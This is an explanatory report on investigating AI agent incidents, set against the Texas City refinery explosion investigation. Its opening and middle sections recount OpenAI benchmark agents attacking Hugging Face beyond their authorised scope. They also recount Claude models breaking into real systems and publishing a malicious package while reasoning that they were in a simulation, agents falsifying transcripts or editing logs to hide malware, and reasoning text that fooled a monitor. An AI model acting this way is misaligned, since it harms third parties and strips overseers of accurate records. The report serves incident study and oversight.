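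Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues also misread "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages. They thought it was a stage of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that assigned work to many of the others. They made this mistake even though they had complete sentences of reasoning with PHASEONE as the subject.

### Why the agents joined the attack

OpenAI first said that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason the agents gave:

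| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are almost equally common, so the table alone doesn't show that the scorer mattered more. The same language model labeled the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. But Wijk and colleagues say that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they did not check the labels in detail. OpenAI's first explanation may therefore have been more incomplete than wrong.

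ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Their interest in the scorer came from this mistaken belief. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

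The agents understood the limits of their task. Their instructions were to use only the specified weakness, and agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent with similar information called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

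This evidence is strong for the individual agents and weaker for the group. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for recognition of the limits, which is enough to show that it occurred repeatedly but not how common it was among the 700.

The wish to help other agents is harder to interpret. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, and described this as altruistic in their reasoning text. An OpenAI researcher suggested a simpler explanation, that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Both explanations could be true, since training could also have produced the altruistic wording, but the investigators could not pursue the question under the terms of the inquiry.

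### What the investigators could not do

The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said this internal research model was no longer available to its own researchers either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the agents to test, for example, whether they would have left Hugging Face alone if OpenAI had told them that nobody would read their transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which was possible in this inquiry.

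Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate the timing. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. They say it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they can't rule out deliberate deception. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk of METR calls the AI analysis "very credulous". The counts of motives are most vulnerable to this problem because they depend on one model's interpretation of what another wrote. The quoted passages are less vulnerable,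 but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the reasoning text, and the rest are paraphrases.

Critics objected to the terms of the inquiry. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, said it covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to the Indian Express. He considers the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging how severe the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

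OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI withheld nothing else that was important to them.

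These terms limit what the report can establish about OpenAI more than what it can establish about the agents. A redaction is unlikely to have produced a passage in which an agent calls its own conduct out of scope. But nearly all the material came from that week, so a reader can't infer that the behaviour was confined to it.

### What Claude models took their surroundings to be

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to their prompts, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection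 open.

| Model | What its reasoning text took the surroundings to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A simulation at first. In all four runs it later recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It noted that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then argued that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026 | Published a malicious software package and continued |
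| An internal research model | A simulation, until it found that the system it had entered had no connection with the exercise | Stopped |

In July, Anthropic attributed most of this to a false belief. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues something its developers did not want. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still blamed operational security, but it also cited motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

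In September Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a summary of the reassessment, reports that Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The reassessment also covers a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the first search had missed a batch of transcripts.

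Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, Anthropic could run its models again. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and out of context, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. According to noze, the model recognised the outputs as real in 1% of its actions during the incident, attributed them to the simulation in 72%, and did not address whether they were real in 27%.

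The contrast is striking, but it does not prove bias, because the test removed the whole session at once, including Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. That statement alone could explain the contrast, just as people told to expect a fire drill interpret a real alarm differently from people who were not told. A cleaner test would give the copies that statement and nothing else from the session.

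The reruns are better evidence. When Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its uncertainty therefore mattered, but less than the July explanation implied, because it continued even when it acknowledged that it might be doing real damage. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which fits the reruns better than "misunderstanding" or "defiance".

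Anthropic also stopped copies of the run at different points to question the model. The model acknowledged the risk most readily just after the decision to publish the package, and less readily later in the run. It also acknowledged more when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The account from a single interview would therefore have depended on when the interview took place and how the questions were worded.

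The reasoning text misled software as well as people. An automatic monitor that looked for reckless actions flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning text, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. When the text repeatedly describes the surroundings as simulated, a monitor has the same reason as the agent to dismiss the harm. An investigator can avoid this by classifying the actions before reading the reasoning text.

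According to noze, Anthropic trusts its internal measurements less than it trusts the chain of thought, partly because a tool that translates activations into words can produce made-up details. It considers comparisons between conditions more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

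### Misunderstanding a limit or disregarding it

Before coding an action as disregard of a limit, an investigator has to show that somebody set the limit and that it reached the agent. A log can show both. The agents at OpenAI had an explicit instruction to use only the specified weakness. Anthropic's prompts did not restrict where the models could look for the hidden data, so a model that recognised a real company's system had at most an implied limit to respect. "Known deviation", the HFACS group for deliberate departures from rules, fits the OpenAI case much better than the Anthropic one.

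Investigators next need to establish whether the agent had the facts that made its action a breach. Reasoning text has a poor record as an explanation of an agent's actions, but it is more useful here because whatever the agent writes becomes part of its input for the next step. If the agent wrote "this is outside my scope" and then issued the command, that statement was in its input when it acted, even if it had no influence on the action.

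Reruns can then show whether better information would have changed the outcome. Applied to the deletion, with a rule against deleting production data, the possible results look like this:

| Evidence | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The server's real name never reached the agent, and the agent stops in reruns that supply it | Misunderstanding |
| The name reached the agent but is absent from its reasoning text, and the agent stops when the name appears beside the file's label | Probably an oversight |
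| The agent wrote that the server was production, and it usually deletes the records in reruns that state this plainly | Disregard |
| The agent wrote that the server might be production, then argued that it was probably a copy | Mistaken inference or rationalisation |

"Data not available" is the only situation-awareness code that an investigator can settle for an agent from a log, because it concerns only what reached the agent. "Failure to observe" and "incorrect mental model" remain hypotheses about processing, although reruns can make them more or less likely. The agent categories of Ezell and colleagues are also hypotheses, except for errors in carrying out an action, which are visible in the output. Intention is the least certain. An investigator can show that an agent continued after writing down the limit and that telling it again made no difference, but saying that it "wanted" to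 break the limit adds nothing the company could test.

Mythos 5 belongs in the last row of the table, which is the hardest. A company could examine this case by keeping the evidence about the server the same and changing the task. In half of the runs, it would ask the agent to delete test records, which the agent could do only if the server was a copy. In the other half, it would ask for a backup of the production data, which the agent could make only if the server was live. An agent that had only misread the evidence should call the server a copy in both halves. If the agent calls it a copy when asked to delete and live when asked to back up, its reading depends on the task. Clearer labels would then help little, and the company would have reason to test the other written limits it had set for the agent.

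## How process-safety investigators work

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle hazardous materials. Investigators cannot rerun a refinery explosion with one input changed, but they can test the surviving instruments. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), shows in detail how the board's investigators work. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed and spouted from a vent stack, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

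### The steps of an investigation

The first step is to decide which incidents to investigate. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, requires employers to investigate every incident that caused a catastrophic release of a highly hazardous chemical or "could reasonably have resulted in" one (process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(m)). The duty therefore covers near misses, although employers still have to judge what could reasonably have happened. The OECD goes further in its guiding principles for chemical accidents and calls for an investigation of every incident involving hazardous substances. It also asks managers to make near misses simple to report and to assure employees that they won't be blamed.

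Operators at BP's Texas City refinery started the unit 19 times in five years, counting the day of the explosion. In 15 of those startups, they filled the tower beyond the range of its level gauge. In two startups since the beginning of 2003, the pressure rose high enough that the relief valves probably opened. BP did not investigate either of those two startups, and it did not treat any of the 18 startups before the explosion as abnormal.

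Next, investigators secure the scene and the records. OSHA requires them to start as promptly as possible and within 48 hours of the incident. If the site is not yet safe to enter, OECD suggests that they interview witnesses, copy electronic data and list possible scenarios. The federal investigators reached Texas City the morning after the explosion, but benzene vapour kept them out of the unit until 1 April. Someone also changed the positions of some valves without recording it, and the investigators could reconstruct only some of the original positions from interviews.

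OSHA's rule requires the investigation team to include at least one person who knows the process and, if a contractor's work was involved, a contractor employee. The OECD adds human-factors expertise and a leader who is independent, as far as possible, of the unit under investigation. A leader from that unit might have to criticise their own decisions.

The team then builds a timeline and tests explanations against it. At Texas City, the investigators used control-system data, logbooks and interviews. Where an instrument was wrong, they calculated what it should have shown. They also considered whether phone calls and a safety meeting had distracted the control-room operator. CSB ruled this out because the calls were few and short, and investigators found no sign in the control data that the meeting had affected his decisions. OECD wants reports to record discarded explanations and why the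 team rejected them. It warns that a team that considers too few scenarios may collect only the evidence that fits them.

After establishing what people did, investigators trace those actions to management systems, such as training, maintenance and the review of changes. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body whose guidance CSB followed, treats an employee's failure to follow a procedure as a symptom of an underlying cause. OECD similarly tells investigators to establish what contributed to an error, such as overwork, an unrealistic procedure or a display with too much data, rather than recording only "human factors" as the cause.

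The investigation ends with a report. Under OSHA's rule, it must give the date of the incident, the date the investigation began, a description of what happened, the contributing factors and any recommendations. The employer must have a system for resolving the findings promptly, document the corrective actions, and review the report with everyone whose job it affects. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, and eCFR's *Incident investigation* (1996) gives its current text. For accidents serious enough to enter a plant's official accident history, the EPA rule also requires the company to identify root causes by a recognised method and finish the report within 12 months. OSHA's paragraph on investigations doesn't mention root causes or set a deadline for completing corrective actions.

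Both rules require employers to keep the report for at least five years, which is short for plants whose towers operate for decades. In February 1994, another tower in the same Texas City unit overfilled after a faulty level transmitter misled its operators. The company could have thrown away the report on that incident six years before the explosion, though it evidently survived, since CSB quotes from it. OECD sets no period and asks companies to store reports where people can easily find them.

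### The Chemical Safety Board's powers

The Chemical Safety Board is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes. It can't fine a company, issue citations or order repairs. After Texas City, OSHA imposed a $21 million fine, then the largest in its history, while the Board sent recommendations to BP, OSHA, a trade union and industry bodies.

Because the Board doesn't enforce the rules, it can examine the agencies that do. It found that federal OSHA had carried out no planned, comprehensive process-safety inspections of oil refineries between 1995 and the explosion, while state agencies had carried out six. The Board also asked OSHA for documents and interviews about the number and training of its inspectors, but had received neither when it published the report.

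In 2025 the White House proposed defunding and closing the Board, but Congress decides whether that happens. Without the Board, companies and regulators would still investigate explosions, but both may have reasons to avoid examining their own part in them.

The Texas City investigations show how much a company's emphasis can differ from an outsider's. BP's final report, published in December 2005, presented the failure of BP personnel to follow procedures as one of the critical factors, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). BP also looked beyond its operators, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). It listed the placement of trailers and the design of the vent stack among four critical factors, and named underlying "system" causes. The Board gave much more weight to BP's management, up to its board of directors in London.

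### What the control-room operator could see

The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The operator had no way of measuring liquid above that, and the reading he did have was falling:

| Time | Liquid in the tower, as calculated afterwards | Level on the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 feet | 8.65 feet (93% of the gauge's range) |
| 11:50 a.m. | 98 feet | 8.4 feet (88%) |
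| 12:42 p.m. | 140 feet | 8 feet (80%) |
| 1:04 p.m. | 158 feet | 7.9 feet (78%) |

The relief valves opened at about 1:14 p.m., and the explosion came at 1:20.

The transmitter inferred the level from the upward push of the liquid on a submerged part. Once liquid covered that part completely, adding more did not change the reading. But heating made the liquid less dense, so it pushed less and the reading fell. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right.

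Other instruments gave him no reason to doubt it. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded during the night but never did. The operators didn't know what level would trigger it, so its silence seemed to confirm that the tower was not too full. A glass panel for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for several years. The transmitter's alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but it also came on during most startups. Across the 19 startups, it had been active for more than 50 hours.

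The operator knew that the outlet valve was closed. He believed he had been told to keep the heavier of the tower's two products out of storage because its tanks were full. The colleague who gave the instruction thought he had said this about the lighter one. They had spoken by phone and radio in an exchange that witnesses described as rushed and vague, and nobody wrote the instruction down. The night shift wrote in its log only that it had "brought in some raff" (raffinate, the liquid in the tower).

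One piece of arithmetic could have exposed the problem. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was also false, since the valve was closed, but even so the difference was large:

(20,000 − 4,100) ÷ 24 ≈ 660 barrels an hour

The two flows appeared on different screens, and the system didn't subtract one from the other. The startup procedure didn't include this calculation, and the operator's training hadn't covered it. After a similar accident at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, Britain's safety regulator had recommended that control systems show an overview of the process and, where appropriate, this calculation.

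Operators also had a reason to keep the level high. The procedure called for a gauge reading of 50%, but the level often swung sharply during startups, and they knew from experience that if it dropped too low, the furnace could shut down or be damaged. Their training had not covered the danger of overfilling, and BP had set no upper limit for the tower's level. CSB therefore describes the departures from procedure as established practice rather than the work of an incompetent crew.

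### Fatigue, staffing and budgets

In Endsley's terms, the operators had lost situation awareness, mainly because the true level was not available to them. CSB uses the term "cognitive fixation" to explain why they kept trying to reduce the tower's pressure without asking why it was rising, and attributes the fixation partly to fatigue.

The day operator had worked 12-hour shifts on 29 consecutive days and slept about 1.5 hours less than usual each night. The investigators multiplied 29 by 1.5 to get a sleep debt of 43.5 hours. This calculation counts every short night equally, so it measures his schedule better than his impairment.

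CSB used a method from NASA and the NTSB to assess whether the conditions for fatigue were present and whether fatigue contributed to the accident. The evidence that the conditions were present is strong, but the evidence that fatigue contributed is weaker because it consists mainly of behaviour that a misleading gauge could also have produced. An experienced supervisor who had left the site that morning phoned in shortly after 1 p.m. and also suggested relieving the pressure. He may have been tired as well, but the crew's description of the tower could have led a rested person to give the same advice. The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim than the report's wording, "likely contributed".

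Staffing is easier to connect to management decisions. One operator controlled three units, and BP assessed that running them in normal conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, which left an hour and a half for the startup and everything else. BP had merged two control-room positions into one in 1999, when it cut fixed costs by nearly 25%. Its reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second control-room operator during startups, but the company brought one in only for certain parts of the work.

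BP also halved its training department's budget between 1998 and 2004 and cut the department's staff from 28 to eight. The department had been asking since 2000 for simulators on which operators could practise handling abnormal situations. After the explosion, the department's head wrote that the main objection had always been cost.

These documents show that cost influenced staffing and training, but they can't establish that a second operator would have prevented the explosion, since that person would have seen the same false level. Someone with more time might still have compared the two flows.

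The decision to merge the control-room positions also shows a gap in the law. OSHA requires a management-of-change review, a formal assessment before a company changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, but the rule doesn't mention staff cuts, mergers or budgets. CSB recommended extending the rule to such organisational changes where they could affect process safety.

### Cause trees and safeguards

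CSB organised its analysis with a logic tree, a form of cause tree. The investigator writes the loss at the top, asks what had to be true for it to happen, and repeats the question for each answer. A simplified tree based on the findings would look like this:

- **Fifteen people died in an explosion**
  - Flammable liquid escaped from the vent stack
    - The tower overfilled
      - Operators kept pumping liquid in
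      - The outlet was closed, after a muddled instruction; BP had no policy on communication between shifts
      - Nothing alerted the operators to the true level; BP started the unit despite reports of faulty instruments
    - The stack was open to the air; in 2002 BP had chosen a cheaper option than connecting it to a flare, which would burn off escaping gas
  - Something ignited the vapour, most likely an idling diesel truck
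  - People were working nearby; BP had placed trailers as close as 121 feet away and had not cleared the area for the startup

All the branches at a given level had to be true, so removing any one would have prevented the event they led to. Some trees also include alternatives, such as two possible sources of a spark, and a remedy then has to deal with each. A tree shows investigators where evidence is missing, but it can contain only the causes that somebody thought to ask about.

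Safeguard analysis starts with the protections instead of the loss. For each one, investigators ask what it was meant to do, whether it was in place and why it didn't stop the accident:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Alarm connected to the level transmitter | Sounded during the night and stayed on, as in many earlier startups |
| Separate high-level alarm | Failed |
| Glass panel for checking the level by eye | Unreadable |
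| Startup procedure | Out of date, and operators routinely departed from it |
| Relief valves | Opened and released about 51,900 gallons of liquid |
| Drum below the vent stack | Too small, so liquid rose up the stack |
| Clearing people from the area | Not done |

The relief valves worked and protected the tower from excess pressure, but they did so by sending liquid into the drum, which created a danger there. An investigator who looked only for broken equipment could miss this. Corrosion had left the drum less able to cool what entered it, but the drum overfilled because it was too small for so much liquid.

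The Center for Chemical Process Safety ranks safeguards by reliability. Passive ones, such as keeping a smaller quantity of a hazardous substance, come first because they have little that can fail. Active ones, such as automatic shutdowns and flares, come second. Procedures come last because they depend on people who may be busy, stressed or tired. The tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level, so every safeguard against overfilling depended on an operator noticing something and acting on it.

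### CAST and the argument over root causes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) as an alternative to tracing a chain of failures. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a hazard. The analyst first identifies the hazard and the limits that should have contained it, such as a maximum liquid level. The analyst then maps who or what was supposed to enforce those limits, from valves and operators up to executives and regulators, along with the instructions passed down and the information sent back up. For each part, the analyst asks what it was responsible for and, where people were involved, what they knew and why their decisions seemed right to them. Finally, the analyst examines the system as a whole, including how it had changed over time and where communication broke down.

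The Board didn't use CAST at Texas City, but its findings fit the method well. The operator relied on a gauge that showed a falling level. BP's managers relied on the personal injury rate, which was a third of the industry average although several workers had died in the previous year. That rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls, so it is a poor measure of explosion risk. OSHA also used injury rates to choose which sites to inspect. People at all three levels relied on reassuring information about the wrong thing. A cause tree can include all three facts, but it would probably put them on separate branches, making the similarity easy to miss.

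CAST takes more work than a short tree and has no natural stopping point, since every regulator has a legislature above it. It is more useful for a case like Texas City than for a leaking valve.

Supporters of CAST often object to the term "root cause". The OECD defines a root cause as a cause whose correction will, as far as possible, prevent the same or a similar accident. Leveson argues that searching for one makes investigators more likely to stop at a convenient answer and gives a false impression that the problem is solved. Dekker also regards the stopping point as the investigator's choice, as do Cedergren and Petersen.

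The CSB's conclusions give the critics some support. The CSB lists weak oversight by BP's directors as a root cause and the siting of the trailers as only a contributing cause. Everyone who died was in or near the trailers, so moving the trailers would have saved those lives, though it would not have prevented the explosion. A properly designed flare system might have prevented the explosion even with the tower overfull. Better oversight would have prevented the deaths or the explosion only if it had led somebody to move the trailers or install the flare.

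CSB's labels make more sense as judgements of how many other accidents a cause could produce. A badly placed trailer endangers the people in it, whereas directors who don't monitor major hazards leave every unit exposed. The refinery had two more serious incidents within months of the explosion. Read this way, the term "root cause" is useful because it directs investigators to look beyond the operator. OECD expects an investigation to lead to several corrective actions anyway, but investigators should say which loss each one would prevent, because readers can't tell from the label alone.

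### Where the practice falls short

*Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025), a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a 2013 survey of inspectors of hazardous sites in the EU. Many of the inspectors routinely assessed companies' investigation reports and often found the same faults. The search for root causes was too shallow or too narrow. Companies favoured technical explanations over organisational ones, and they corrected the equipment involved but not similar equipment elsewhere. Some companies investigated mainly to meet a formal requirement or to protect themselves against legal claims.

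The survey records inspectors' impressions rather than a count of reports, and practice may have changed since 2013. Only 36% of the inspectors were confident that they could extract lessons and other information from public accident databases.

CSB quotes a similar criticism from the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The board wrote that many investigations find the broken part and the person closest to it, then fix the part and "replace or retrain the individual responsible". At Texas City, that would have meant a new transmitter and a reminder to follow the startup procedure. The next operator would still have had a procedure that didn't fit the work and a tower with no automatic shutdown.

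Even good recommendations may never be carried out, so a system that tracks them needs evidence that someone has acted on them. In 2001 a BP review proposed requiring a supervisor on shift for every planned startup and shutdown. The target date was December of that year, but the item was still open when CSB reported in 2007. Another item called for a simulator or regular drills on hazardous situations. BP recorded the drills as in place, but a 2004 audit found no evidence of them. A review of whether the unit's relief valves were the right size was due on 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

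Companies also fail to apply lessons from accidents at other sites, including their own. At Milford Haven in 1994, operators pumped liquid into a tower for several hours while its outlet was shut and the instruments gave false readings. The British regulator sent the lessons to the industry, including BP. In December 2005, nine months after Texas City, BP overfilled a tower during a startup at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, and flames shot out of two furnaces. The outlet valve was closed, and a newly installed level transmitter had failed.

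CSB (2025), a digest marking the twentieth anniversary of Texas City, also cites the Board's report on a fatal release and fire at another BP site involving naphtha, a flammable liquid. Wood and Allford observe that serious accidents still often result from well-known types of failure, for example during maintenance or loading.

Such repetitions prove that some lessons were lost, but not that investigations rarely work. A refinery that installed an automatic shutdown after reading about Milford Haven, and then never overfilled a tower, would not appear in any list of accidents. To estimate how much investigations prevent, researchers would have to track recommendations over time and compare plants that adopted them with similar plants that didn't. Wood and Allford's handbook does not cover how to put lessons into practice, and they find that learning usually stops once someone has filed the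 report.

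## Process-safety practice compared with AI incident analysis

A US refinery must begin investigating an explosion within 48 hours, but a company whose AI agent deletes its data can usually decide whether to investigate.

| | Process safety in the United States | AI incidents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an investigation | A catastrophic release of a highly hazardous chemical, or an event that could reasonably have led to one | Laws cover certain serious harms; otherwise the company decides |
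| Who runs it | The employer, with a team that must include certain people; the CSB investigates some accidents independently | Usually the developer or the company using the system, sometimes with invited outsiders |
| Powers to obtain evidence | The CSB can enter sites and subpoena records and witnesses | Invited outsiders see what the company lets them see |
| Preservation of records | Prompt start; employers keep the report for five years | Each company sets its own policy, and some logs last 30 days or less |
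| Near misses | Employers must investigate the serious ones | Mostly outside the reporting laws |
| How far causes are traced | To management systems, and in CSB reports to regulators | EU law requires an investigation; California and New York require only a description |
| Follow-up | Employers must resolve findings and document corrective actions | Mostly voluntary |

### What the law requires after an AI incident

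The European Union's AI Act imposes the most demanding duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

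Most of this has yet to take effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 applies only to these systems, so it should have little effect before then.

The postponement doesn't cover the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. Providers using the European Commission's template for these reports first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give definitive root causes in the final report. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice committed signatories to a root-cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues objected in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to carry one out or what information to use.

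California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but it doesn't require them to analyze the cause. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and a brief description of what happened.

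New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act adopts California's definition of a safety incident and, like California's law, requires only notification. An earlier version tied safety incidents to much greater harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The company in the hypothetical deletion would probably not have to report it under any of these laws. Nobody was hurt, the company didn't develop the model, and a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system under EU law. California may not require a report even for the attack on Hugging Face, because its law counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The law's clause on deception might apply, but only if the agents' conduct materially increased catastrophic risk. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic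 congressman who wants mandatory reporting, told the Indian Express that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary".

### Near misses and late discoveries

Unlike OSHA's rule, most legal definitions of an AI incident require actual harm. California's clause on deception is an exception because it can apply before any harm occurs.

A broader reporting duty would create more work for companies and for the officials who read their reports. Its supporters reply that harms that look minor individually can be severe in total. For example, if the same agent deleted a day's records at each of a hundred small firms, no single loss might be large enough to report, and only the developer could notice the pattern.

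Developers can't rely on monitoring software to find every such event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Discovery can also be slow. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* discusses hacking by AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026. Detection took at least several days in every case, and weeks or months in some. People notice a tower explosion immediately, but a company may not know for some time that its agent has done anything wrong. A 48-hour rule for AI would therefore have to run from the discovery of an incident.

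### How long to keep the logs

By the time someone discovers an incident, the logs may be gone. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If the company in the invented case had discovered its loss after five weeks, the developer's log might already have been deleted. OSHA's five-year rule covers the finished report, not the raw data, so it is not directly comparable.

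Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers (the companies that put an AI system into use) store complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer if an incident needs further investigation. The logs would include the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, along with timestamps and version identifiers. Companies could extend the initial period where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can make purchases or delete live data.

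They also want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after an agent uses it. For the deletion, these records would show what each database contained just before the command.

Complete logs contain personal and confidential information. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller ones to investigators who ask. Without regulation, companies would have to share these logs voluntarily, and uncertainty about liability may discourage them from documenting incidents at all.

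Even a complete activity log would not show why the company removed the second confirmation. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also preserving organisational records, including changes made after deployment, documented safeguards and how people approve decisions. Without these records, the only trace of the removal might be an email or someone's memory of a meeting.

Investigators of AI incidents also have to consider whether the agent altered the evidence. At Texas City, the level transmitter gave false readings but had no way to change the operators' logbook. In a test at the AI Security Institute, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. Transformer reports that when someone pointed out the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical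 infrastructure. At a minimum, a company should keep a copy of the log where the agent can't write to it.

### METR's call for independent investigations

In July 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious ones. A METR report from May documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

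METR wants investigators to establish what happened, which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

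These questions are mainly about the agent, whereas the CSB's report on Texas City also examined staffing, budgets and the regulator. An investigator who answered only METR's questions about training might discover what taught the agents to attack other systems, but not who approved an experiment with so many agents and such weak isolation. The outside investigation at OpenAI largely excluded the organisational side. The summary reposted by beSpacific (2026) lists OpenAI's own investigation process among the subjects that the outside investigators did not cover.

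Anthropic has since allowed broader access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This brings METR much closer to the access the CSB can obtain than six days on site did, but METR still depends on Anthropic to grant it, whereas the CSB has a statutory right.

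Money can also compromise independence. Anthropic named Accenture its first "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation that examines safety from inside the company. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The OECD's advice on who should lead a plant investigation addresses the same problem.

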